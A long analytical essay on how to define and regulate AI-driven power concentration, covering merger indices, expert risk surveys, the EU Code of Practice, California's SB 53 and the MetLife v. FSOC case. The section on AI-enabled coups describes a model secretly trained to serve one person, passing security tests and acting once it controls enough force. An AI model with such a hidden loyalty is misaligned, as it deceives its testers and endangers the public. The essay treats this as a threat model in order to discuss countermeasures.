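Some researchers want a single framework for measuring power concentration. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, starts from a long disagreement in the social sciences about what power is. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the ability to impose one's will on others despite their resistance. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Later critics found this too narrow. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that people also exercise power by keeping a subject from being debated, and Steven Lukes added the ability to shape what others want.

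An AI company might have all of these kinds of power. It could force a startup with no other supplier to accept worse terms, persuade legislators never to schedule a bill for debate, or offer a chatbot that gradually leads users to see the company's dominance as natural. The last would be the hardest to detect because users would not feel overruled.

Kim and colleagues' paper cites the theorist Mark Haugaard's view that power is a "family resemblance" concept, meaning that the word covers a group of overlapping ideas and no single definition is best. The index needs a narrower subject, so the paper limits it to power that one actor exercises over another. This leaves out what Haugaard calls dispositional power, a capacity that someone has whether or not they use it.

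The paper describes each relationship between two actors along six dimensions, most of them taken from Dahl. A cloud company's power over a university laboratory might look like this:

- **Bases** are the resources the company can draw on, such as its chips.
- **Means** are the ways it can use them, such as raising the price of access.
- **Scope** is the behaviour it can affect, such as which experiments the laboratory runs.
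- **Degree** is how much it changes the probability of that behaviour. If a price rise cuts the chance of a particular experiment from 80% to 30%, the degree is 50 percentage points.
- **Cost to the company** might be lost sales.
- **Cost to the laboratory** is what it gives up by complying.

Kim and colleagues apply this framework to four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They acknowledge that none of these groups is uniform. The technology sector, for example, includes giant corporations and small startups, which differ greatly in power.

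The index does not yet exist. A handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists ten steps for building an index, and the paper carries out only the first, developing a theoretical framework. The remaining steps include choosing data, filling gaps in it, putting the measures on a common scale, weighting them and testing how sensitive the results are to these choices. The paper recommends settling the details through several rounds of anonymous consultation with experts from all four groups.

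The weighting could decide which actor ranks as more powerful. Suppose a company scores 90 for its bases and 30 for its means, while a government scores 40 and 85. With equal weights, the government leads by 62.5 to 60, but if bases count for 60% and means for 40%, the company leads by 66 to 58. Kim and colleagues recognise that the dimensions may not be comparable and consider it futile to look for one absolute measure of an actor's power. They plan to publish a detailed profile of each actor alongside any summary figures.

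The evidence is also hard to interpret. The paper concludes that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, and cites falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of highly capable models. Investment may well strengthen the largest companies, but cheaper hardware and widely available models could also help their competitors, universities and the public. Without data on who benefits, it is unclear whether these two trends concentrate power or spread it.

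Even with a finished index, a regulator wouldn't know when to act. Kim and colleagues do not want to equalise power, because they think some differences are desirable, such as a government's greater power to make law. They hope policymakers will use the index much as US competition authorities use a measure of market concentration. Unlike that measure, the proposed index combines quantities in different units and has no published threshold.

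### How merger law measures concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of ten equal companies scores 1,000.

Suppose four AI companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000 points. If the two smallest companies merge, their combined 30% share contributes 900 points instead of 500. The merger therefore raises the index by 400 points, to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging companies' shares, in this case 2 × 20 × 10.

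The US Department of Justice (DOJ) and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) review mergers. Under their joint *2023 Merger Guidelines*, they presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The 2010 guidelines set these thresholds at 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The merger of the two AI companies exceeds both sets of thresholds.

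Other mergers fall between them. If six companies have shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the index is 2,000. If two of the smallest merge, it rises by 200 to 2,200. The agencies would presume this merger illegal under the 2023 guidelines but not under the 2010 guidelines. The arithmetic cannot determine which threshold is right. ITIF's *The Merger Guidelines Memoranda* (2025), a commentary from a technology policy think tank, criticises the 2023 guidelines as a product of "misplaced concerns about increased concentration".

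The thresholds have nonetheless survived a change of government. In *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to staff, Ferguson (2025), the FTC's chairman under President Trump, confirmed that the Biden-era guidelines remained in effect. He argued that if each new administration might rescind the guidelines, businesses could not plan around them and courts would consider them too partisan to rely on. They were still in use in autumn 2026, when Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) treated them as current. This is some evidence against the sceptics' fear that officials will interpret any structural rule to suit their own politics, at least when the rule rests on a number that both parties have reason to keep.

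### A presumption that companies can rebut

When a merger exceeds the thresholds, a court treats the concentration as evidence of harm unless the companies show otherwise. This rebuttable presumption goes back to the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*, which concerned a merger of two of the largest banks in Philadelphia. The Court held that judges should block a merger that produces a company with an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless clear evidence shows that the merger is unlikely to harm competition.

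The government then doesn't have to predict exactly how much prices will rise, but it still has to define the market and prove the market shares. The companies can respond with facts that the shares leave out, such as that new competitors could enter easily or that one of the merging companies is about to go bankrupt. The two smallest AI companies might show that the one with 10% of the market has lost its only major customer and cannot pay for another year of development.

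That last defence is hard to establish. According to Mondaq, a company must show a grave probability of failure and little or no prospect of recovering through bankruptcy, and the FTC may also ask whether it has looked widely for another buyer. When a struggling Ohio hospital agreed to join a local competitor, the FTC pressed it to look further. The hospital abandoned the deal and found a buyer that ran no hospitals in the area. The FTC had examined the hospital's circumstances rather than relying on the presumption, and patients kept an independent competitor.

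Courts seem to accept this approach. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Covington, found that judges cited the guidelines most prominently for the presumption based on concentration. Almost all the opinions it reviewed relied on principles also found in earlier guidelines, so they are better evidence of support for the general method than for the lower thresholds.

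### How redefining the market changes the number

Every market share depends on how the market is defined. Suppose the four AI companies sell chatbots for writing office documents, and a court decides that the chatbots also compete with ordinary office software. If the chatbots make up a quarter of this wider market, the companies' shares fall to 10%, 7.5%, 5% and 2.5%. Merging the two smallest companies now adds only 25 points (2 × 5 × 2.5), well below the required increase of more than 100, so the presumption no longer applies to the same merger.

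Lawyers fought over this kind of decision in 2026, when the FTC tried to stop Henkel, which makes Loctite construction adhesives, from buying its competitor Liquid Nails. The FTC alleged that the purchase would produce a highly concentrated market and was therefore presumed unlawful under case law and the joint guidelines. Its market definition covered only adhesive cartridges sold by big retail chains, and both companies attacked that definition in their opening statements (Kowarski, 2026, *Loctite, Liquid Nails owners dispute FTC market definition at US trial*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini inferred from the complaint that a market of all construction adhesives would not have triggered the presumption.

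In August 2026, after a seven-day trial, a federal judge blocked the purchase, according to the FTC (2026). Besides citing market shares, the agency had alleged that each company long viewed the other as its main competitor and, as Wilson Sonsini noted, that Henkel planned to raise prices after the purchase. Such evidence helps a judge decide whether a narrow market definition reflects how companies compete or merely produces a convenient market share.

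Defining an AI market could be harder than defining one for a product such as glue. A company might sell access to a model, build the same model into office software and use it to provide customer service. A judge would have to decide whether these uses belong to one market, and a new product could make the answer obsolete within months. But the companies would know what the government had to prove and could contest it with evidence, which they could not do if they were charged with having too much power and the term was left undefined.

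### What the merger index leaves out

Merger control applies only when companies combine, so its thresholds don't apply to a company that reaches 80% of a market by building a better model. Other parts of competition law may apply, but they generally require evidence of improper conduct as well as size.

The index also isn't designed to measure political influence. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2024 that some lower courts read the merger statute as mainly about economic welfare, and that it was unclear whether courts would treat market structure as important for its own sake. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), another law firm's review, describes a case where the difference mattered. The DOJ declined to challenge Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery because it thought the merger unlikely to harm competition or consumers. Twelve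 state attorneys general sued over markets for films and cable programming. They settled for several commitments, including an independent editorial board of journalists for the news networks CBS and CNN, although market shares can't be used to determine whether a news network needs such a board.

Control of compute is similarly hard to measure. A cloud company might own 60% of the advanced chips in a country but have leased most of them to competitors for ten years. An index based on ownership would show one dominant company, while one based on use would show compute spread across several. Ownership is the better measure of control only if the company can cancel the leases. A regulator can measure both ownership and use, but has to read the contracts to know which figure describes control.

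The causal path also needs more detail than a market share can provide. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, offer one of the more specific accounts of how AI could concentrate economic power:

1. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero.
2. Journalists, researchers and artists can still earn money if something limits copying, such as copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of extracting useful insights.
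3. AI makes it much easier to extract value from public information without paying the people who produced it.
4. Companies with enough capital and computing power capture most of that value, which strengthens them further and leaves others with less reason to produce information.

They argue that, taken to an extreme, this could concentrate financial and informational power in very few hands, or even a single organisation. A critic can test the individual steps, for example by checking whether news publishers lose revenue as AI companies gain it.

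The fourth step looks weakest. If information is easy to copy, competitors may also be able to copy what AI companies produce, and Vincent and colleagues themselves note that laboratories try to train on the output of leading models. Responding to a related argument about open models, they say such models may not spread power if the best systems keep their lead or if profiting from any model requires a lot of capital. Both conditions are measurable, but the argument depends on their lasting for years.

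They propose that producers of information bargain collectively with AI companies. They also ask governments to protect this bargaining legally, because an agreement among competing publishers on the terms they will accept can look like a cartel, which competition law may prohibit. Such protection would reduce the power of a few buyers by deliberately allowing sellers to have more.

### What 272 experts believed

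Experts take the danger seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks for the next five years.

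The experts gave power centralisation a mean severity of 3.47 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), just below the highest score of 3.49. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 18.0% if organisations and governments continued their existing practices, and at about 11% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

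It is less clear what the experts were rating. The survey called the risk "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its description mentioned power, resources and inequality together. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as irreversible global authoritarian rule. One expert might have imagined monopolists overcharging customers by more than $100 billion and another a military dictatorship, but their estimates would go into the same average.

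The study also shows less agreement among the experts than the 18.0% average might suggest. The 95% confidence interval, 12.1% to 24.8%, describes uncertainty about the panel's mean, and individual estimates could be much further apart. Saeri and colleagues formally tested for consensus on who was vulnerable and who was responsible, and the experts agreed, for example, that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. The researchers did not formally test for consensus on severity. They report that the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks like power centralisation, where there is no historical record on which to base an estimate.

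The estimates may be too high. People who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and earlier studies found that specialists gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. The drop from 18% to 11% is also weak evidence about any particular policy, because the survey did not specify which measures counted as pragmatic. The study supports giving the problem priority, but it does not show which of the three kinds of concentration deserves it.

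In written comments, experts said they expected power concentration to persist because compute has economies of scale, advantages grow with access to better models, and commercial and political power reinforce each other. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual models cannot resolve these causes, which fall under competition policy, labour protection and other areas of government.

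### How a small group could seize power with AI

The most specific causal account concerns political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize a government normally needs many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to keep the state running afterwards. Some may refuse or reveal the plot. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check, and the paper describes three ways this might happen.

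The most direct way to concentrate power is for a head of state or military commander to replace people with AI systems loyal to one person. Suppose a capital's garrison has 1,000 soldiers under 20 officers. A president who wants to arrest the legislature has to persuade most of those officers, and each has time to object. If 1,000 drones take orders from the president's account instead, the president can carry out the arrests without persuading anyone.

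The loyalty could also be secret. A senior employee at an AI company might train a model to serve him while appearing to obey its lawful users. The model would pass the army's security tests, and the army's leaders, unaware of the hidden loyalty, would put it into service across the army's equipment. It would act on that loyalty only once it controlled enough force to defeat them.

A small group might also keep the most capable AI to itself. If its systems were far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, the group could use them to accumulate power until it could take over, even if it started with little or no formal authority.

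All three accounts assume AI much more capable and autonomous than a useful office assistant, and the first two require the state to give such systems control over the use of force. A hidden loyalty has to survive testing and later retraining. Exclusive access matters only if the group keeps its lead long enough to use it before competitors or governments respond. These assumptions could prove false, but each is clear enough to argue about, which was one of the sceptics' demands.

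The account also implies countermeasures specific to the harm. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties and share advanced capabilities with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from independent suppliers. Using five suppliers makes a government less exposed to a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems, but doesn't protect it against a president whom all five suppliers' systems obey. The government would also need rules about who can give the systems orders.

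Researchers lack a measure of how close a country is to such a coup. The number of people who must cooperate is a promising indicator for a single military unit, much like the minimal coalitions in Moon and Boudreaux's model, but nobody has a method for adding it up across an army, a police force and a civil service. Kim and colleagues' index would probably also miss much of the danger, because it focuses on the exercise of power, and a plotter may not use their capacity to seize control until the day of the coup.

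A dangerous concentration of power does not mean that catastrophe will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step from an initial failure to a permanent disaster needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. The same reasoning applies to concentration. A company with 80% of a country's computing capacity does not thereby control the army, and even a successful coup might not last. Someone who predicts permanent rule by a few has to explain why courts, the public, foreign governments and the plotters' own allies would all be unable to reverse it.

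### Which kind of concentration can support a rule now

Market concentration is concrete enough to justify regulation in advance. Merger law defines the harm as reduced competition, uses a published indicator, and relies on a causal account that courts have tested for decades. Its weakest point is market definition, which companies can challenge in court. Governments could apply the same method to mergers between AI developers or between cloud providers without a new theory of power. They could not use it to justify limits on a company merely because it is politically influential. Any new restriction would also have to avoid driving out small firms, which would concentrate the market further.

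The risk from concentrated control of compute and models is almost as concrete. Officials could require large owners to report how much capacity they hold, who uses it and who can cancel access. Compliance would be easy to check, and the reports would provide the figures needed to decide whether stronger rules make sense. Capping any one owner's share would require better evidence that depending on an owner of that size causes harm.

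The account of how AI could concentrate political power is the most alarming, but the indicator for it is the poorest, so a general ban on "concentrating power with AI" would leave officials to decide what it meant. Legislatures could pass narrower rules without a national index of political concentration. For example, they could require two officials from separate chains of command to authorise any use of an AI-controlled weapon, and forbid the armed forces to deploy one that a single person can command alone. Inspectors could test whether the weapon accepts an order from only one official.

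## How the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 chose which risks to cover

The European Union and California have both passed laws that require companies to look for certain harms from the most advanced AI models. EU legislators defined these harms broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole, but the experts who turned the definition into detailed guidance cut the list of required risks to four. California's legislators chose a definition that covers only sudden disasters.

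### The EU's broad definition

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. It places extra duties on providers, the companies that develop and supply AI models, when a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". They have to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 3(65) of the Act, reprinted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

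- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
- It can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model and their customers.

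Gradual disempowerment could arguably meet all three criteria. If only the most capable models could do most of a ministry's work, the risk would depend on high-impact capabilities, affect society as a whole and spread to every agency that bought the software. But the definition does not specify what a provider should measure. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risk that include harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

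The Act leaves the detailed list of risks to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission. Signing it is voluntary. But providers that don't follow it may face closer scrutiny because they have to show compliance in some other way, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says the Commission's AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

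### How one list became two

The experts published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025, and the list of risks changed in each.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Wider harms to society |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Companies "may identify" others, such as effects on economic stability and human agency |
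| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Companies had to consider a separate list, which included economic stability and human agency |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A separate list for "potential consideration", which included financial stability and democratic processes |
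| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies identify any others themselves |

The division into two lists therefore dates from the second draft. CDT criticized the third draft, in which the drafters moved discrimination off the main list.

The drafters also narrowed the definition of manipulation, a risk they kept. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation" of knowledge, which are changes in a whole society. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), manipulation meant distorting people's behaviour so that they take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm on a large scale. Researchers could have 500 volunteers talk to a model and count how many change a decision, but that experiment wouldn't show whether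 a country's newspapers were becoming more alike.

The second draft of the Code mentioned one plainly structural risk, the failures that could follow if a whole system relied on a few models. For example, if 80% of hospitals used the same model to order medicines, one fault could leave most of them short of drugs in the same week. The corresponding list in the third draft refers to critical infrastructure but omits this kind of dependence.

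### The drafters' reasons

With the second draft, the drafters published the considerations behind their choices. They asked whether the harm could arrive quickly, set off further harms or be irreversible, and whether a few people or events could cause it. They also asked, among other things, whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether anyone had shown that aspects of it could be assessed, and whether a provider could assess it.

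Gradual disempowerment does badly on speed and worse on the last question. Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a software company, which sells an accounting tool to 2,000 firms. The developer can measure how well the model does accounts, but not how many bookkeepers those firms dismiss or whether they would have bought a competitor's model and dismissed them anyway. The Code's first draft had allowed for risks that develop gradually and risks with no clear actor behind them, which is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk. But it listed these only as characteristics a risk might have, and companies did not have to assess a risk just because it had them.

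The drafters said they shortened the list in the third draft to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also said that other parts of the AI Act, or EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. They stressed that they still considered those risks serious.

For each of the four risks on the main list, a provider had to describe at least one way its model could cause the harm, define a level of risk it would consider unacceptable, and make its best efforts to find quantitative indicators. The sceptics want lawmakers to have a definition, an indicator and a causal model before they regulate, but the EU's drafters told companies to work out much of this after the law had passed.

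That approach gives companies a lot of discretion. The second draft had asked them to define their risk levels, where possible, on a scale comparable across companies. The drafters later removed this request because it conflicted with the flexibility they had given companies in defining those levels. One developer could therefore treat a model as unacceptable once it could attack a single power station unaided, while another could set the threshold at ten.

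The third draft made these levels optional for risks outside the main four, because respondents had said the levels might not be appropriate. The drafters also limited a forecasting duty to dangerous capabilities after respondents pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. On this point, the drafters accepted a mild version of the sceptics' argument about measurement.

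### Whether serious harms became optional

CDT argued that the third draft made it optional for companies to assess threats to fundamental rights and discouraged them from doing so. CAIDP, an AI policy group that took part in the drafting, also complained that the text was moving away from protecting those rights.

The third draft did require providers to assess some other systemic risks. A provider had to select any that it could reasonably foresee and that were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, but the provider itself decided whether a risk met these two conditions. CDT pointed out that outside assessors only had to examine the risks the provider had identified. A company could therefore pass an independent assessment without anyone examining a risk it had overlooked.

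CDT also disputed the drafters' reading of the law, arguing that a model's reach should count as well as its novel abilities, because a biased model may underlie thousands of products. Suppose an advanced model and one from five years ago are equally biased against older job applicants. On the drafters' reading, the bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of the advanced model need not treat it as a systemic risk. CDT would treat the bias as systemic if enough employers relied on the model.

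The wording of Article 3(65) supports the drafters' position, since it requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities and treats reach separately. But the examples in Recital 110 suggest that legislators expected some discrimination to qualify. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could become more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding is right, at least some discrimination grows with capability and could meet the drafters' test, so it is hard to justify removing the whole category on that ground alone.

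The drafters' reliance on other laws is even weaker. According to CDT, the EU's law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it may not cover a developer that supplies a model to recruitment firms. The AI Act regulates recruitment software, but the software's maker has to manage only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers technical information. If the bias comes from a model that the maker has bought access to and cannot retrain, the duty to manage it may not fall on anyone who can fix it.

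### Vagueness, lobbying or the provider's view

When the drafters shortened the list, they removed illegal discrimination and kept loss of control, so they were not simply choosing the most definite risks. Illegal discrimination is among the better-defined harms on any of the lists. A tester can submit 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the model prefers one group. Loss of control, by contrast, has little history to measure, and one of the drafters' examples of an unacceptable level of this risk was a model that sabotages the development of future models.

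The EU Code of Practice's drafting principles called for stricter measures where severe harm was uncertain, and its second draft recognised the precautionary principle for risks that science could not yet fully assess.

The provider's limited view better explains why broader structural harms were left off the Code's main list. Effects on economic stability and human agency were not on that list even in the first draft. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) covers only providers of models, not the products built with them. A provider can test whether its model helps someone build a weapon, but it can't learn from tests whether voters are losing influence over their government. The difficulty is partly that these harms are poorly defined, since nobody has agreed what the provider should look for. But even with a perfect national index of human influence, a provider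 could not tell how much its own model had contributed to any decline.

The role of lobbying is harder to judge. The drafters held workshops for providers and received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. They often credited "stakeholder feedback" for changes without identifying who had asked for them. Companies had an obvious legal argument for a shorter list, because the Act requires them to assess only risks that meet its definition, and a Code that added others would exceed the law. The drafters' emphasis on high-impact capabilities is consistent with that argument, but they could have reached the same reading without pressure.

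Companies also wanted different things. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected to the four selected risks themselves in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft. It wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns rather than predict the state of the technology years ahead.

### California's single incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and places heavier duties on those with high revenues. The statute, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to either of two results:

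- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

Under SB 53, the harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must do one of several listed things. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* lists, among other things, giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or assault without meaningful human oversight. The summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also lists loss of control.

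The numbers make the definition clearer, but they don't come from a theory of when harm becomes catastrophic. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. An accident that killed 70 would meet the enacted definition but not the earlier one. Companies still have to judge which risks are "foreseeable" and "material".

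Three imaginary cases show what the single-incident condition does:

1. An AI system acting without human oversight attacks a power company and destroys $1.5 billion of equipment in a weekend. A foreseeable and material risk of this would count as catastrophic.
2. Over three years, copies of the same system carry out 300 unrelated attacks, each of which destroys $5 million of equipment. The total is again $1.5 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold.
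3. Over five years, 400 employers each use AI to replace 100 workers, who lose an average of $50,000 in earnings. The 40,000 workers lose $2 billion between them. There is no single incident, no damaged property in the ordinary sense and no listed conduct.

The third case would still fall outside the definition if its losses were 1,000 times larger or the threshold were one dollar. A bloodless coup using obedient military drones could also fall outside it, even if the coup ended a country's democracy, because it might injure nobody and cause very little damage.

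SB 53's sponsors wanted companies to disclose how they handle disasters, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk suits that purpose. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a review by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts this focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. But defining the harm clearly does not establish how safe a company's precautions must be. A California Legislature analysis notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Officials can check much more easily whether a company has published its explanation than whether its precautions would work.

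California's lawmakers obtained enforceable terms partly by leaving structural harms out, and the EU's drafters did so partly by leaving those harms to companies' discretion. This supports the sceptics' claim that such harms are hard to put into a rule for model developers, but it does not show that no rule could cover them. A legislature could, for instance, set a threshold of $1 billion in property damage over three years from all cyberattacks involving the same model. The 300 small attacks would then count, and the threshold would be as definite as California's.

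Lost jobs are harder to add up in this way. A firm that dismisses 100 people may have done so because of AI, a recession or both, and separating these causes takes data from many firms, including ones that didn't adopt AI. No developer has those data, but a labour ministry or national statistics office could collect them. Legislators who want the harm assessed could assign the work to a public body and require developers to report only what they know, such as which industries buy their models and how much each industry uses them.

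## MetLife v. FSOC: the evidence a court required for a systemic-risk decision

US financial regulators have had the power to act in advance against one structural risk since 2010. That year, in response to the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of the heads of the main financial regulators, led by the Treasury Secretary. The council may designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, for stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve if serious financial distress at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The company need not have broken any rule or be in trouble.

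By 2016 the council had designated four companies. Only the insurer MetLife sued, and it won. The judge's reasons show what evidence a US court required before officials could act on a systemic risk.

### How the council reached its decision

In its 2012 guidance, the council sorted the factors that Congress had told it to consider into six categories. Three concerned the damage that a company's distress could do to others: its size, its connections to other firms, and how easily customers could replace its services. The other three concerned how vulnerable the company was to distress: its debt, its risk of having to repay money before it could raise any, and how closely other regulators already supervised it.

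The council also defined a threat to financial stability, which would exist only if the financial system malfunctioned badly enough "to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". The damage might spread, it said, if a company's lenders and customers lost money directly, or if the company had to sell assets so quickly that their prices fell and other owners lost money too. Systemic risk in finance therefore had a definition, indicators and a causal model, which the sceptics say structural risks from AI lack.

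The council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering designation. Staff met the company 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014 the council voted 9–1 to designate it.

Andrias, Barr and colleagues (2015) summarised the council's evidence in *Brief of Professors of Law and Finance as Amici Curiae Supporting Defendant*. The brief was filed for fifteen professors who supported the council, several of whom had served in the Obama administration. Investors held more than $130 billion of MetLife's debt, and customers could withdraw about $50 billion fairly quickly with little or no penalty. The council also examined money-market funds, which savers treat as almost as safe as cash. Eleven funds could fall below the one dollar per share that their investors expect to get back if MetLife's debt lost 15% of its value, and 65 could if the debt became worthless.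 In 2008, fear of such losses led investors to withdraw $300 billion from these funds within days of the investment bank Lehman Brothers going bankrupt.

### What the judge could review

Congress let courts ask only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this standard, the agency has to examine the relevant data, consider the relevant factors and explain its decision satisfactorily, but it doesn't have to show that it chose the best policy. It also can't abandon its own published policy without acknowledging the change.

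In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Rosemary Collyer, a federal trial judge in Washington, nonetheless annulled the designation. She found that the council had assumed MetLife's distress without assessing how vulnerable the company was, added up exposures without projecting losses, and ignored the cost of designation.

### Assuming that the company was in distress

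The council had started by assuming that MetLife was in serious distress and asked only what would follow. MetLife objected that the council had promised in its 2012 guidance to assess the company's vulnerability. The council replied that all six categories measured the effects of distress, and that it had never committed to estimating how likely distress was. Collyer called this position "undeniably inconsistent" with the guidance, in which the council had written that companies with high debt and little supervision were "more likely to be more vulnerable".

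Under a 2009 Supreme Court decision, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it. It needn't prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The council's lawyers insisted that it had not changed its policy, so they could not point to any reasons for a change.

Collyer therefore did not rule that every systemic-risk regulator must estimate the chance of failure. At the hearing she had even spoken favourably about the council's reading of the statute itself, according to *Resistance Is Not Always Futile* (2016), a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. One of the memo's authors was a former Treasury lawyer who had worked on the case.

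### Adding up exposures

The council noted that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of security backed by MetLife and "could sustain losses". It used similar phrases throughout its decision and treated the losses as large enough to damage the economy. "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," Collyer wrote. She objected that the council never projected how much investors would lose, which institutions would respond by selling assets, or how those sales would destabilise markets.

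A lender can lose much less than its exposure. For example, a bank might lend MetLife $10 billion and hold $8 billion of collateral, meaning assets it can sell if MetLife doesn't repay. If MetLife failed, and the bank sold the collateral for $8 billion and recovered half of the remaining $2 billion in bankruptcy, it would lose $1 billion on a $10 billion exposure.

MetLife had asked the council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from its figures. The council refused, partly out of a reasonable concern that selling collateral in a crisis could push prices down and hurt other owners of the same assets. If a rush of sales cut the price of the imaginary bank's collateral by a quarter, the bank would get only $6 billion for it and lose $2 billion in the end. That risk is a reason to estimate the fall in price, but it doesn't justify treating the whole $10 billion as a loss.

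Collyer's criticism may have been too sweeping. Andrias and colleagues pointed out that the council had tested MetLife's own analysis of asset sales with methods from published research. The tests suggested that only nine other US firms could do more harm than MetLife through forced sales. Paul, Weiss observed that Collyer would probably have had to work through a lot of such analysis if she had reviewed its merits, rather than whether it followed the guidance. Still, ranking tenth does not establish that MetLife's sales would significantly damage the broader economy, which was the standard the council had set itself.

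Congress also allowed the council to designate a company without considering distress, if the company's size, interconnectedness or mix of activities could threaten financial stability. Collyer thought the council's way of measuring MetLife's connections fitted this standard. But the council had relied only on the distress standard, which requires a causal link from the company's distress to wider damage.

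### Ignoring the cost

The council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, arguing that the Dodd-Frank Act didn't require it. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision against the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency could regulate power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary", and it had decided to do so without considering the estimated cost of $9.6 billion a year. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the council to consider any other "risk-related factors" that it deems appropriate. Collyer reasoned that cost was such a factor because billions of dollars in new expenses could make MetLife more vulnerable.

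The duty to consider the costs of designation is hard to fulfil. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the stricter rules for insurers, so nobody knew how much they would cost. Companies may also reorganise to avoid the expense. Before the ruling, MetLife had announced that it would separate its US retail business, partly for this reason. The law firm Paul, Weiss asked how a regulator should weigh these costs if they lead a company to break itself up, making the financial system safer.

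### Which duties would apply to other regulators

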